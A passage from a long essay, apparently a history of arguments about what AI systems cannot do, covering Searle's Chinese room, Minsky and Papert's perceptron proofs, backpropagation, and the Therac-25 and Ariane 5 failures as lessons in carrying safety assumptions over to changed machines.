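Gödel's theorem did limit the theorem-proving programs of the day, which derived results from fixed axioms, and it limits any later machine that works the same way. But the theorem shows only that a consistent system cannot prove particular sentences, and it is hard to think of a dangerous act that would require a machine to prove one. Lucas also protected his conclusion by definition. He wrote that anything so complex that his argument no longer held for it would not count as a machine for his purposes, and that its builder would have created a mind. His conclusion therefore does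 not rule out any invention, which is also why no invention could refute it.

### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) makes the only argument in this section that does not depend on how people make the program. Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to match the symbols by shape and pass other symbols back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a computer also only manipulates symbols by their shape.

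Searle's immediate targets were symbolic programs, especially those that the computer scientist Roger Schank and his colleagues had built to answer questions about short stories, such as one about a customer in a restaurant. He had a strong case against the claim that these programs literally understood the stories. They could answer that the customer probably ate the meal because a programmer had written down what usually happens in restaurants. Some critics replied that the understanding belongs to the whole system of person, rulebook and symbols. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work entirely in his head, and would still not understand Chinese. Philosophers continue to disagree about whether his answer defeats the objection.

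In 1990 Searle extended his Chinese room argument to neural networks. He replaced the room with a gymnasium full of people who each do the job of one unit in a network, and said that nobody there understands Chinese either. If the argument is sound, it applies to a transformer as well as to Schank's programs, so someone who accepts it has no reason to reconsider when the architecture changes.

Searle's Chinese room argument applies this broadly because it makes no prediction about behaviour. Searle stipulated that the room's answers are perfect, and he did not object to using computers to simulate thinking. If the people outside ask in Chinese how to break into a bank's computers, the room returns what a knowledgeable native speaker would have written. If someone connects the room's output to the bank, the money moves whether or not anyone inside understands the symbols.

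## The perceptron proofs and the verdict on neural networks, 1958 to 1989

When Arthur Samuel made an exception for neural networks in 1960, the best-known one was the perceptron. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, had announced it in Washington in 1958 with the US Office of Naval Research, which paid for the work. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published a book of proofs about what perceptrons can and cannot do. The book's best-known theorems are correct, but many people took them to rule out neural networks in general, a belief that lasted into the 1980s.

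### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Rosenblatt's machine, the Mark 1, had a retina of 400 light sensors in a 20-by-20 grid. The sensors fed 512 association units, each of which received signals from at most 40 sensors through fixed wiring, largely random. The association units fed eight output units through connections whose strengths, or weights, could change. An output unit multiplied each incoming signal x by its weight w, added up the results, and switched on if the total exceeded a threshold θ:

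w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ

Researchers trained the machine by showing it pictures with known answers. If its answer was right, nothing changed. If a unit stayed off when it should have come on, the weight of every active input went up and the threshold went down. If the unit came on when it should have stayed off, the opposite happened.

Rosenblatt's convergence theorem guarantees that this procedure will classify all the training pictures correctly after a finite number of corrections, if some setting of the weights can. The usual short proof treats the threshold as one more weight and reverses the signs of every example that should switch the unit off, so that a right answer means a total above zero. Suppose some list of weights u, scaled to length 1, gives a total of at least γ > 0 on every example, and no example is longer than L. The weights w start at zero, and each correction adds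 the misclassified example to w. This raises u·w by at least γ. It raises the squared length of w by at most L², because the misclassified example had a total of zero or less. After k corrections, kγ ≤ u·w ≤ |w| ≤ L√k, so k cannot exceed (L/γ)².

The theorem applies only if suitable weights exist, and the early demonstrations did not test that limit. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with the people involved, describes the Washington demonstration, in which a simulated perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or right of its field and answered correctly 97 times in 100. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". An Oklahoma newspaper ran the headline "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy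 Robot That Thinks".

Rosenblatt complained about the headlines, and in his technical writing he was frank about the machine's limits. It grouped pictures by how many sensors they shared, so it could not recognise a square that had moved to a different part of the retina. In 1962 he published a list of fifteen open problems, including how to train the connections before the last layer.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

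The best-known limit concerns exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose that a single threshold unit, connected directly to the inputs, computes it. The four possible inputs then impose four conditions:

- Input (0, 0) must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
- Input (1, 0) must give 1, so w₁ > θ.
- Input (0, 1) must give 1, so w₂ > θ.
- Input (1, 1) must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the two middle inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition. No weights work, so no training rule can find any that do. This was already known in 1969. Olazaran points out that J. K. Hawkins had used the same example in a 1961 review.

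In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) analysed a more powerful device. Their perceptron has a retina R, a set of points that are each black or white. It applies any number of yes-or-no tests, called "partial predicates", to the picture on the retina. Each test has a weight, and the perceptron outputs 1 if the weights of the tests that come out true add up to more than a threshold. The tests are fixed in advance, and only the weights and the threshold can change.

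Without some restriction on the tests there would be nothing to prove, because one test could examine the whole picture and compute the answer. So Minsky and Papert asked how many points each test must examine. The order of a task is the smallest number k such that some perceptron can do the task with tests that each depend on at most k points. XOR has order 2, since a single test that looks at both inputs is enough. A perceptron in Minsky and Papert's sense can therefore compute XOR unless each of its tests is limited to one input.

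Some tasks that seem to require a view of the whole picture have a low order. A figure is convex unless a white point lies on the line between two of its points. A perceptron can check every triplet of points on a line separately and reject the figure if any check fails, so convexity has order 3 however large the retina is.

Parity, the question of whether the number of black points is odd, is the opposite extreme. Its order is |R|, the number of points on the retina, so at least one test must look at every point. Liu (2023), in *Reading Perceptrons*, sets out the proof:

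1. One can rewrite any test on k points as a weighted sum of simpler tests, each of which asks whether all the points in some set of at most k are black.
2. Parity stays the same when points swap places. One can therefore average the weights over all rearrangements, after which sets of equal size have equal weights.
3. If t points are black, the number of all-black sets of size i is a polynomial of degree i in t. The perceptron's total is thus a polynomial in t of degree at most k.
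4. This total must be above the threshold when t is odd and not above it when t is even. As t runs from 0 to |R|, it crosses the threshold |R| times. A polynomial of degree k can do so at most k times, so k is at least |R|.

No association unit in the Mark 1 was connected to more than 40 of the 400 sensors, so no setting of the machine's weights could have computed parity over the whole retina. Connecting units to all the sensors would not have made the task practical either. Minsky and Papert showed that if each unit tests whether all the points in a particular set are black, and the weighted totals for odd and even pictures differ by at least 1, the largest weight must be at least 2^(|R| − 1), where |R| is the number of points on the retina. For 400 points, that is about 10¹²⁰.

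The other famous theorem is about connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. Suppose that each test covers only a small region of the retina, and that the figure is three long parallel bars with a short link at each end joining the middle bar to either the top or the bottom one. If both links go to the top bar, the bottom bar is loose and the figure is in two pieces, so the total must not exceed the threshold. Moving only the left link down connects the figure, so it must raise the total above the threshold. The same is true of moving only the right link down. No test is wide enough to cover both ends, so moving both links adds both increases, and the total is still above the threshold. But now the top bar is loose, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as one piece. The contradiction is the same as in XOR, with the two ends of the figure as the inputs.

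Minsky and Papert proved a similar result for tests that look at a limited number of points anywhere on the retina. The order of connectedness, meaning the number of points such tests must look at to tell whether a figure is connected, grows without limit as the retina grows. On a grid of 100 by 100 points with opposite edges joined, they found that the tests would have to look at many hundreds of points each.

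All these results apply to a particular design, in which fixed tests, each covering a limited part of the picture, feed a single weighted vote. Minsky and Papert did not present them as limits on all machines. They pointed out that an ordinary computer program can easily decide both parity and connectedness because it can work through the picture step by step. A program for connectedness also needs very little memory. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, questioned in a 1970 review whether the tasks mattered. He wrote that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and Rosenblatt was trying to model human perception. That is a fair defense of perceptrons as models of the brain, but it does not help anyone who wants a perceptron to do these tasks.

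### The guess about more layers

Minsky and Papert knew that adding layers would remove the limits on what a network could compute. In a passage reproduced by the quotation site Quotewise, they noted that one could build a universal computer entirely out of threshold units. They thought this was trivial, because a class of machines that includes every computer is too broad to have a useful theory. But they doubted that anything interesting about the perceptron, such as its learning theorem, would carry over to a network with many layers.

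They described this doubt as a guess. In the passage, which Olazaran quotes at length, they wrote that it was important for researchers "to elucidate (or reject) our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They added that someone might discover "some powerful convergence theorem" for many-layered machines, or a deep reason why none existed.

Some evidence supported the guess. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had built a network called Madaline and looked for a way to train more than one layer of it. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". A group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had the same trouble with its own machine, Minos. By 1969 several capable teams had failed to solve the problem, but none had shown that it was insoluble, and the evidence came from only about a decade's work with threshold units.

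### Hidden units and backpropagation

A hidden unit is a unit between the input and the output. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, show how a network with a single hidden unit solves XOR. Both inputs connect to the hidden unit with weight 1, and its threshold is 1.5, so it comes on only when both inputs are on. The output unit receives the two inputs with weight 1 and the hidden unit with weight −2, and its threshold is 0.5.

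| Input (x₁, x₂) | Hidden unit h | Total at output, x₁ + x₂ − 2h | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Parity on a larger retina is just as easy to arrange. The network has one hidden unit for each point, and each unit is connected to the whole retina. The first unit's threshold is set so that it comes on when at least one point is black, the second's when at least two are, and so on. Their connections to the output have weights +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, so the total is 1 for an odd number of black points and 0 for an even number. This is consistent with the theorem, since every hidden unit depends on every point. But no weight is larger than 1, whereas a perceptron with all-black tests needs weights of about 10¹²⁰ for a retina the size of the Mark 1's.

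A person chose the weights in both of these networks. The perceptron rule can't find them because it requires the correct output of every unit, and the training examples give only the correct output of the whole network. If that output is wrong, it isn't obvious which hidden unit caused the error. Threshold units make this worse, because a small change in a weight usually has no effect but occasionally flips the unit's output.

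Backpropagation solves the problem by using units whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so that calculus can determine how much each weight contributed to the error. It has two stages. In the forward pass, the network computes its output layer by layer. The backward pass starts with the error at the output and works back through the same connections. With the usual S-shaped unit, the error signal δ for an output unit with output o and target t is

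δ = (t − o) × o(1 − o).

A hidden unit has no target, so its signal comes from the units it feeds. Each of their signals counts in proportion to the weight of the connection:

δ = o(1 − o) × (sum of each later unit's δ times the connecting weight).

Each weight then changes by a small constant times the δ of the receiving unit times the output of the sending unit. Suppose an output unit gives 0.8 when it should give 0. Its δ is (0 − 0.8) × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.128. A hidden unit with output 0.6 feeds it through a weight of 2, so the hidden unit's δ is 0.6 × 0.4 × (−0.128 × 2), or about −0.061. Because this δ is negative, the weights from the hidden unit's active inputs will go down. The unit will then be less active next time, which is the right direction because it was pushing the output up. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass.

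*Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, a letter to *Nature* by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), brought the method to a wide audience. David Parker and Yann Le Cun had found variants independently. One network in the letter learned to detect whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical, using two hidden units, after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns. Another trained on 100 of 104 facts about relationships in two family trees and gave the right answers for the other four. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams also explained that a perceptron could learn how to weigh its features but could not learn new ones, because its intermediate units had fixed input connections.

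Minsky and Papert were right to doubt that the perceptron learning theorem would extend to layered networks. Backpropagation adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error, and it can stop at weights that are better than any nearby but not the best overall. Rumelhart and colleagues had no proof that this would not happen, but in their experience it rarely did serious harm. Minsky and Papert were wrong to expect that research on layered networks would be sterile without such a theorem. Developers still train transformers by backpropagation, with no general guarantee that it will find the best weights.

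In 1989 several mathematicians, among them George Cybenko, proved what became known as the universal approximation theorem. They showed that some network with one layer of S-shaped hidden units can approximate any given continuous function on a closed and bounded region, staying within any chosen margin of error above zero over the whole region. Researchers had long known that networks with hidden units could compute any function of on-off inputs, if only by devoting one unit to each possible pattern, and the theorem extended this to continuous quantities. It does not limit the number of hidden units, which may be impossibly large, or show that training will find the weights. Layered networks can represent nearly anything, but they lack the perceptron's guarantee of learning anything within the much smaller range it could represent.

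### How the book was read

Olazaran's *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) argues that people took the proofs to show that neural networks could make no further progress and that researchers had to abandon them. He attributes this reading to the rise of symbolic AI, which by then had the funding and the institutional support. Symbolic researchers could present *Perceptrons* as confirmation that theirs was the only serious approach. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon counted "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" as evidence for the symbolic approach. By that time, most of the people who might have developed a competing hypothesis had left the field or lost their funding.

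Many researchers had left neural networks before Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* came out in 1969. Widrow turned to adaptive filters in about 1965, and his group's learning rule later helped telephone modems cancel echoes. Around the same time, the SRI group ran out of money for Minos, its neural network machine. It hired one of Minsky's former students and started to build Shakey, a mobile robot that used symbolic AI. Rosenblatt carried on but could not get money for a large machine, and he died in a boating accident in 1971. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter of a university course, attributes more than a decade of lost progress to people drawing conclusions that went beyond the book's theorems. The dates make it hard to blame the book for so much of that loss. Widrow and the SRI researchers mainly recalled being unable to train more than one layer of a network.

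The book's arguments may have had some effect before 1969, since Minsky had been making them at conferences since about 1960. Olazaran thinks the book's publication settled a dispute that was already going against neural networks. He is right that nothing in the book logically required anyone to give up on them, but he is less convincing when he treats the outcome as mainly a contest of rhetoric and allies. The theorems had been proved, and the lack of a training method was a real obstacle that better rhetoric would not have removed.

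Block had identified the error in the wider reading in his 1970 review. He wrote that the simple perceptron was a "temporary handhold" for its supporters, and that Minsky and Papert had treated it as the final structure. Widrow similarly told Olazaran that they had defined perceptrons narrowly enough to prove that perceptrons could do nothing, while his own group was already working with more complicated networks.

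Minsky and Papert defended themselves in an expanded edition of their book in 1988. Papert (1988) also gave his own account of the dispute in *One AI or Many?*, which summarised part of the new material. He argued that he and Minsky had asked what networks are good for, not whether they are good, and that more than half of the book was about surprising things that perceptrons can do. AI researchers wanted a single mechanism for all intelligence, he wrote, so they read a study of one mechanism's limits as a verdict on the whole approach. But he conceded that there had been "some hostility" behind the work, that he and Minsky had wanted to stop money going to what they saw as misleading applications, and that the book was misleading in suggesting that one-layer perceptrons were the heart of the subject. Minsky had been less guarded in an interview published in 1981, saying that there had been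 several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969, "but our book put a stop to those".

The new edition also attacked the revival. Papert pointed out that a network trained by backpropagation had needed 2,232 presentations to learn XOR, which has only four cases. He and Minsky warned that the recent successes were all on toy problems, and that no theory showed the networks would still work at a realistic size. This was a fair description of the evidence in 1988, but it was a new argument, about how much training layered networks need, and the theorems of 1969 did not establish it. Bottou (2017), in the *Foreword* to a later reissue, thinks the more useful question is what Minsky and Papert understood that network researchers had missed, and that whether the book killed perceptron research is the wrong one.

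People who retell the story often leave out the conditions. *Re: Chunking intelligence functions*, a message to an internet mailing list, says Minsky and Papert proved that a two-layer perceptron could not compute XOR, "which killed off the entire, then-nascent field". Its writer admits to oversimplifying. The limit applies only if no intermediate unit receives both inputs. Critics of the book leave out conditions too. In July 2026 O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, announced an article on the "sterile" remark and called the remark the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. The announcement quotes the intuitive judgement but omits the request that someone elucidate or reject it. Minsky and Papert had offered the judgement as an open question, but people have used it as proof both that networks were finished and that the two men were fools.

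The dispute was about what networks could do and who should get funding, and it hardly touched on danger outside the newspapers. The verdict affected expectations about risk only indirectly. Samuel had wanted people to examine networks that learn from reward and punishment much more closely once they became practical. Anyone who believed that such networks would never be practical could postpone that examination indefinitely. Backpropagation removed the main reason for that belief, and it produced networks whose internal connections nobody had chosen.

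## Therac-25 and Ariane 5: safety assurances carried over to changed machines, 1985 to 1996

Many readers of *Perceptrons* dropped the conditions from its theorems. Engineers can make a similar mistake when they reuse a part from an earlier machine, because its good record there may depend on something the new machine lacks. Two well-documented cases are the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and the first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up in 1996.

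### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a narrow beam of electrons, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper tumours, it fired the electrons at a target that gave off X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened these out. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray mode needed about 100 times the beam current of electron mode. A turntable moved the right equipment for each mode into the beam's path. If the machine fired at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received an enormous dose.

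The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had built two earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, with the French company CGR. For each, the partners added a computer as a convenience to an accelerator that hospitals had already used without one, and they kept the hardware safety features. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks, which block operation when something is out of position, and independent circuits that monitored the beam. AECL designed the Therac-25 around computer control from the start. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains that the company reused software from both earlier models but chose not to duplicate all of their hardware protection, replacing much of it with software checks.

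The Therac-25's software could miss an operator's corrections. After the operator finished typing the prescription, one part of the program set up the beam, which included about eight seconds of adjusting magnets. Another part, running at the same time, positioned the turntable. If the operator changed "x" for X-rays to "e" for electrons within those eight seconds, the turntable moved to the electron position but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The program apparently had no check that the two matched.

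On 21 March 1986, an experienced Therac-25 operator in Tyler, Texas, corrected a typing mistake in a patient's treatment settings. When she started the treatment, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". It reported a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested, because the beam had overwhelmed the instruments that measured it. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed, and it fired again. Three weeks later, the same malfunction occurred with another of her patients. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they could reproduce it, which took practice because it occurred only if they typed the correction quickly enough.

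A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. The estimates for the six accidents are rough:

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000, possibly twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer that November |
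| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Skin grafts and minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Died of the overdose after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Already terminally ill; died in April of complications related to the overdose |

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, wondered whether his Therac-20 had the same fault. Whenever a new class of students started using it, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble disappeared for months. Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions triggered the same bug. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the bug only blew a fuse. The machine's clean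 record was evidence about its software and hardware together, and gave little evidence of how the software would behave alone.

AECL's own safety analysis did not look for such faults. In March 1983 the company drew up a fault tree, a diagram that traces a dangerous event back to the failures that could cause it. Leveson lists its assumptions in *Medical Devices*. AECL's analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and they left out any that remained. They also assumed that software does not wear out, and that a computer makes errors only because of faulty hardware or random disturbances such as stray alpha particles. Software does not wear out, but for the same reason it repeats a design error every time the conditions that trigger it occur. The analysts put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, and the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, and justified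 neither number.

Such figures made the accidents harder to recognise. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL blamed a faulty switch on the turntable, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure. It modified the switches and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". When Yakima reported its first injury, AECL replied with two pages of technical reasons why the Therac-25 could not have caused it. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed the machine could have malfunctioned after such an improvement.

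The second Yakima overdose had a different cause. The program added one to a counter on each pass through treatment setup, and it skipped a check of the turntable's position whenever the counter read zero. The one-byte counter could not go above 255, so it rolled over to zero on every 256th pass. The operator happened to give the "set" command at that moment, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position. AECL then added hardware, including a circuit to stop the beam after one excessive pulse and an independent sensor for the turntable's position. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended such a sensor in September 1985, before four of the six accidents.

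### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 made its first flight on 4 June 1996. About 37 seconds after the ignition sequence began, it swerved off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the cause to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's design, and especially its software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

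The software calculated the horizontal bias, a quantity related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. It stored this as a 64-bit floating-point number, which can represent very large values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can only represent values from −32,768 to 32,767. If the horizontal bias went above 32,767, the conversion would fail and cause an error.

A programmer can prevent a failed conversion by adding code that checks the value first. The developers had looked for conversions that might fail, found seven variables at risk, and protected four of them. They did not protect all seven because each check used some of the computer's capacity, and they had set a target of using at most 80% of it. They left the horizontal bias and two others unprotected because they reasoned that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

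This conclusion was correct for Ariane 4, whose trajectory kept the horizontal bias within the limit during the first 40 seconds of flight. But the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to test it, and wrote that the developers had not fully understood what values the variable could take after lift-off. Such a test would have shown which trajectories the conclusion held for.

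Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. If the bias grew in proportion, any value above about 6,550 on Ariane 4 would have been too large at the same moment on Ariane 5. A variable that never used more than a quarter of its range on Ariane 4 could therefore have looked very safe and still have failed on Ariane 5.

The calculation was for aligning the inertial system before lift-off, and the rocket did not need it in flight. On Ariane 4 it kept running for 50 seconds after the system entered flight mode, so that the launch team could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold. The team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence, but its developers kept the feature to stay consistent with Ariane 4, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked. The calculation failed about ten seconds before it was due to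 switch off.

The specification required the inertial system's processor to shut down after any error. Its designers were thinking of random hardware faults, which a backup unit protects against well. But the backup ran identical software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the resulting forces tore the rocket apart.

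Tests could have caught the error. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the inertial system's specification, so nobody tested the equipment against it. In simulations of the complete flight, engineers replaced the real inertial system with a software model, partly because they considered the real one fully qualified. The Board accepted the technical reasons for this substitution but saw a definite risk in relying on earlier qualification or on previous use in Ariane 4. After the accident, engineers ran the software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

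### How the conditions went missing

In both cases, people relied on a feature of the old machine that the new one lacked. The Therac software had depended on circuits that stopped the beam when the program made a mistake, and the Ariane software on a slow build-up of horizontal velocity. People assumed the new machine would share the feature, and no procedure required anyone to check. The Ariane inquiry board found nothing in the source code explaining why three variables were left unprotected, and it judged that the volume of documents had unintentionally hidden the assumption from outside reviewers.

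A written condition would have helped the Ariane developers much more than AECL. They had discussed the variable that failed, and the project had the new trajectory, so a note beside the conversion saying "safe only on the Ariane 4 trajectory" would have led them directly to the problem. AECL could not have recorded the editing bug, which it did not know about. But it could have recorded that the Therac-20's safety record depended on hardware that would stop an unsafe beam whatever the software did. Stating such a condition does not require knowing what might go wrong.

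Leveson and Turner recommended that engineers record the reasons for their design decisions so that later changes would not accidentally undo those decisions. They also argued that safety is a property of the whole system in which software runs, so moving a well-tested program to a new machine does not make that machine safe. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board asked the project to identify every implicit assumption in the flight software, state restrictions on equipment use explicitly, and give justification documents "the same attention as code".

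### Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers in many industries already write safety cases, which are arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Goal Structuring Notation, from the University of York in the early 1990s, is a way to diagram these arguments. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six main elements. A goal is a claim, and a solution is a reference to evidence. A strategy explains how smaller claims support a larger one, and a justification gives the reason for a choice. Contexts and assumptions record the conditions on which the argument depends.

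A context limits the scope of a claim, for example to one model of rocket. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support, and the claim holds only if it is true. Both apply to the entire argument beneath the claim, so the author does not have to repeat them. An engineer could have drawn the Ariane reasoning like this:

- **Goal:** converting the horizontal bias to 16 bits cannot fail in flight.
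- **Context:** Ariane 4, during the 40 seconds after lift-off when alignment is still running.
- **Assumption:** horizontal velocity stays below a stated limit throughout that time.
- **Solution:** an analysis of the horizontal bias along the planned trajectory.

Anyone copying this diagram into the Ariane 5 files would have had to change the context, and would then have seen that the assumption needed checking. Drawing it for Ariane 4 would also have helped, because the engineer would have found no trajectory analysis to cite as the solution.

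But an engineer can also use the notation to diagram a bad argument. AECL could have entered "any remaining software errors are negligible" as an assumption. The working group acknowledges that using the notation does not establish that an argument is true. It recommends that reviewers actively challenge the claims, and the 2021 version has symbols for recording their objections. Someone also has to monitor whether the assumptions are still true, because the notation cannot detect when they stop being true.

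### Assumption-Based Planning

RAND, which had released Dreyfus's 1965 report on AI, developed a method for monitoring assumptions while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes the method's five steps. Planners list the assumptions beneath an existing plan, identify those that plausible events could overturn during the period the plan covers, and then define signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions for these vulnerable assumptions.

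In the later book *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls an assumption load-bearing if the plan's success depends heavily on it. His example is a dinner on a restaurant patio, for which the assumption of good weather is both load-bearing and vulnerable. A forecast of rain is a signpost, a warning that the assumption is failing. A shaping action, such as repairing an unreliable car before the dinner, makes an assumption more likely to hold. A hedging action, such as asking a neighbour whether their car will be available, prepares for its failure.

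For Ariane 5, the signpost would have been the new trajectory, which was available years before the launch. The Board's recommendation that sensors should never stop sending their best estimates was a hedging action, since it would help even if some other assumption in the software proved false. The Therac-20's protective circuits were also a hedge, because they protected patients from a software error that nobody had identified. AECL left them out of the Therac-25 when it decided to trust the software.

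Signposts are harder to define for political or social change. Dewar and colleagues considered the assumption that the United States would remain the main guarantor of global stability. A United Nations peacekeeping mission might show that this was changing, but neither one mission nor three out of four would settle the matter, so planners have to decide in advance how many would count. Royal Dutch/Shell had a clearer case when considering a very expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic. The investment depended on high gas prices, which depended on an informal European limit on Soviet gas. Shell's planners worked out what Soviet reform would look like and who might lead it, and their list included Mikhail Gorbachev before he took power.

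### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator measures whether a claim about a system still holds while people are using it, whereas a signpost usually warns of a change in the outside world. Airlines and regulators use the term "safety performance indicator" broadly for statistics such as the rate of runway incursions. The engineer Philip Koopman and UL 4600, a 2020 standard for self-driving vehicles, tie each indicator to a particular claim in the safety case. If the claim is that a car almost never passes a cyclist too closely, the indicator is how often it does so, with a threshold set beforehand. When the rate exceeds the threshold, the claim is false as stated, even if nobody has been hurt, and the developers have to find out why.

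The blown fuses in Chicago could have served as an indicator of this kind. If AECL had claimed that the Therac-20's software never set up an unsafe beam, it could have collected a report each time the protective circuits stopped one. Under that claim there should have been no reports, but the students were causing several blown fuses a month. Hospitals treated the fuses as a nuisance because no one had connected them to a claim about the software.

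The Therac-25's dose instruments read low during the overdoses, so a count of recorded overdoses would have stayed at zero while patients were dying. An indicator has to come from a measurement that the suspected fault cannot corrupt. Frequent false alarms also led operators to stop treating malfunction messages as warnings. One therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

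No indicator collected in flight could have saved the first Ariane 5, because the first horizontal bias value above the limit of 32,767 led to the rocket's destruction. But engineers could, for example, have measured how close the value came to that limit in simulations or on each Ariane 4 flight. When the first failure is catastrophic, tracking how the safety margin shrinks is more useful than recording failures.

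### Evidence that the methods work, and criticism of safety cases

The evidence for these methods is mostly experience and examples. Dewar and colleagues admitted that no short-term test could prove that a planning method works, and that even following one plan for years would show little without a competing plan for comparison. They proposed judging the method by whether planners found it useful. This is a weak test because planners may also like a method that only makes them feel thorough.

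Dewar later described cases in which the method had exposed an assumption planners had missed. In late 2000 his team pointed out that a manufacturer's plans all depended on continued economic growth, and the head of planning agreed to consider a downturn. The market fell before the company had fully done so. In 1987 the team found that a proposed military doctrine depended on the United States keeping its lead in long-range weapons, and the Army changed the doctrine in response. The cases are good evidence that outsiders can find hidden assumptions, but they do not show that the organisations did better as a result.

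Serious accidents are too rare, and projects too different, for a simple comparison of projects with and without safety cases. The best support for recording assumptions comes from accidents such as Ariane 5, where investigators could identify the missing condition and show that testing it would have revealed the fault. This evidence is biased by hindsight, because investigators know which assumption failed, while before the launch it was one of a great many.

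Critics of safety cases object that writing one can become a substitute for thinking about safety. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's recently completed safety case had missed the danger. Engineers had added a hot-air system and equipment for refuelling in flight over the years, and he found that these changes had contributed to the fire risk. The people responsible for the safety case were supposed to re-examine the aircraft in its current state, but he found that they had treated the job as a paperwork exercise because they assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service must be safe anyway.

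Leveson's more basic objection is that people who must show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and would learn more by trying to show how it could cause harm. AECL's letter to Yakima supports her. It was in effect a short safety case, and its two pages of technical argument persuaded the hospital to stop suspecting the machine. The Ariane board had a similar worry about reviews, and recommended having outsiders examine the substance of the arguments instead of confirming that the required checks had been done.

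Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, have people who knew the aircraft write them, and rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. This would answer part of Leveson's objection, but a shorter document still depends on someone having the authority to delay a launch or withdraw a machine when a condition fails. Engineers have also kept making AECL's choice to rely on software instead of hardware safeguards. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that where hardware backups still exist, software often controls them.

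## What neural networks and transformers were said to be unable to do, 1988 to 2026

After backpropagation became widely known in 1986, few researchers doubted that layered networks could learn something, and critics turned to what they would never learn. Over the next four decades, critics argued that networks could not recombine familiar parts, that a transformer could not follow a long chain of steps, that a language model's mistakes would accumulate until its answers were worthless, and that no such model could handle a problem unlike those in its training data. These were scientific claims about ability, seldom meant to reassure anyone. But each could be used as a reason not to worry, because a system that only repeats what it has seen, or becomes incoherent after a few hundred words, is unlikely to carry out a harmful plan that nobody has shown it.

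### Fodor and Pylyshyn on systematic thought

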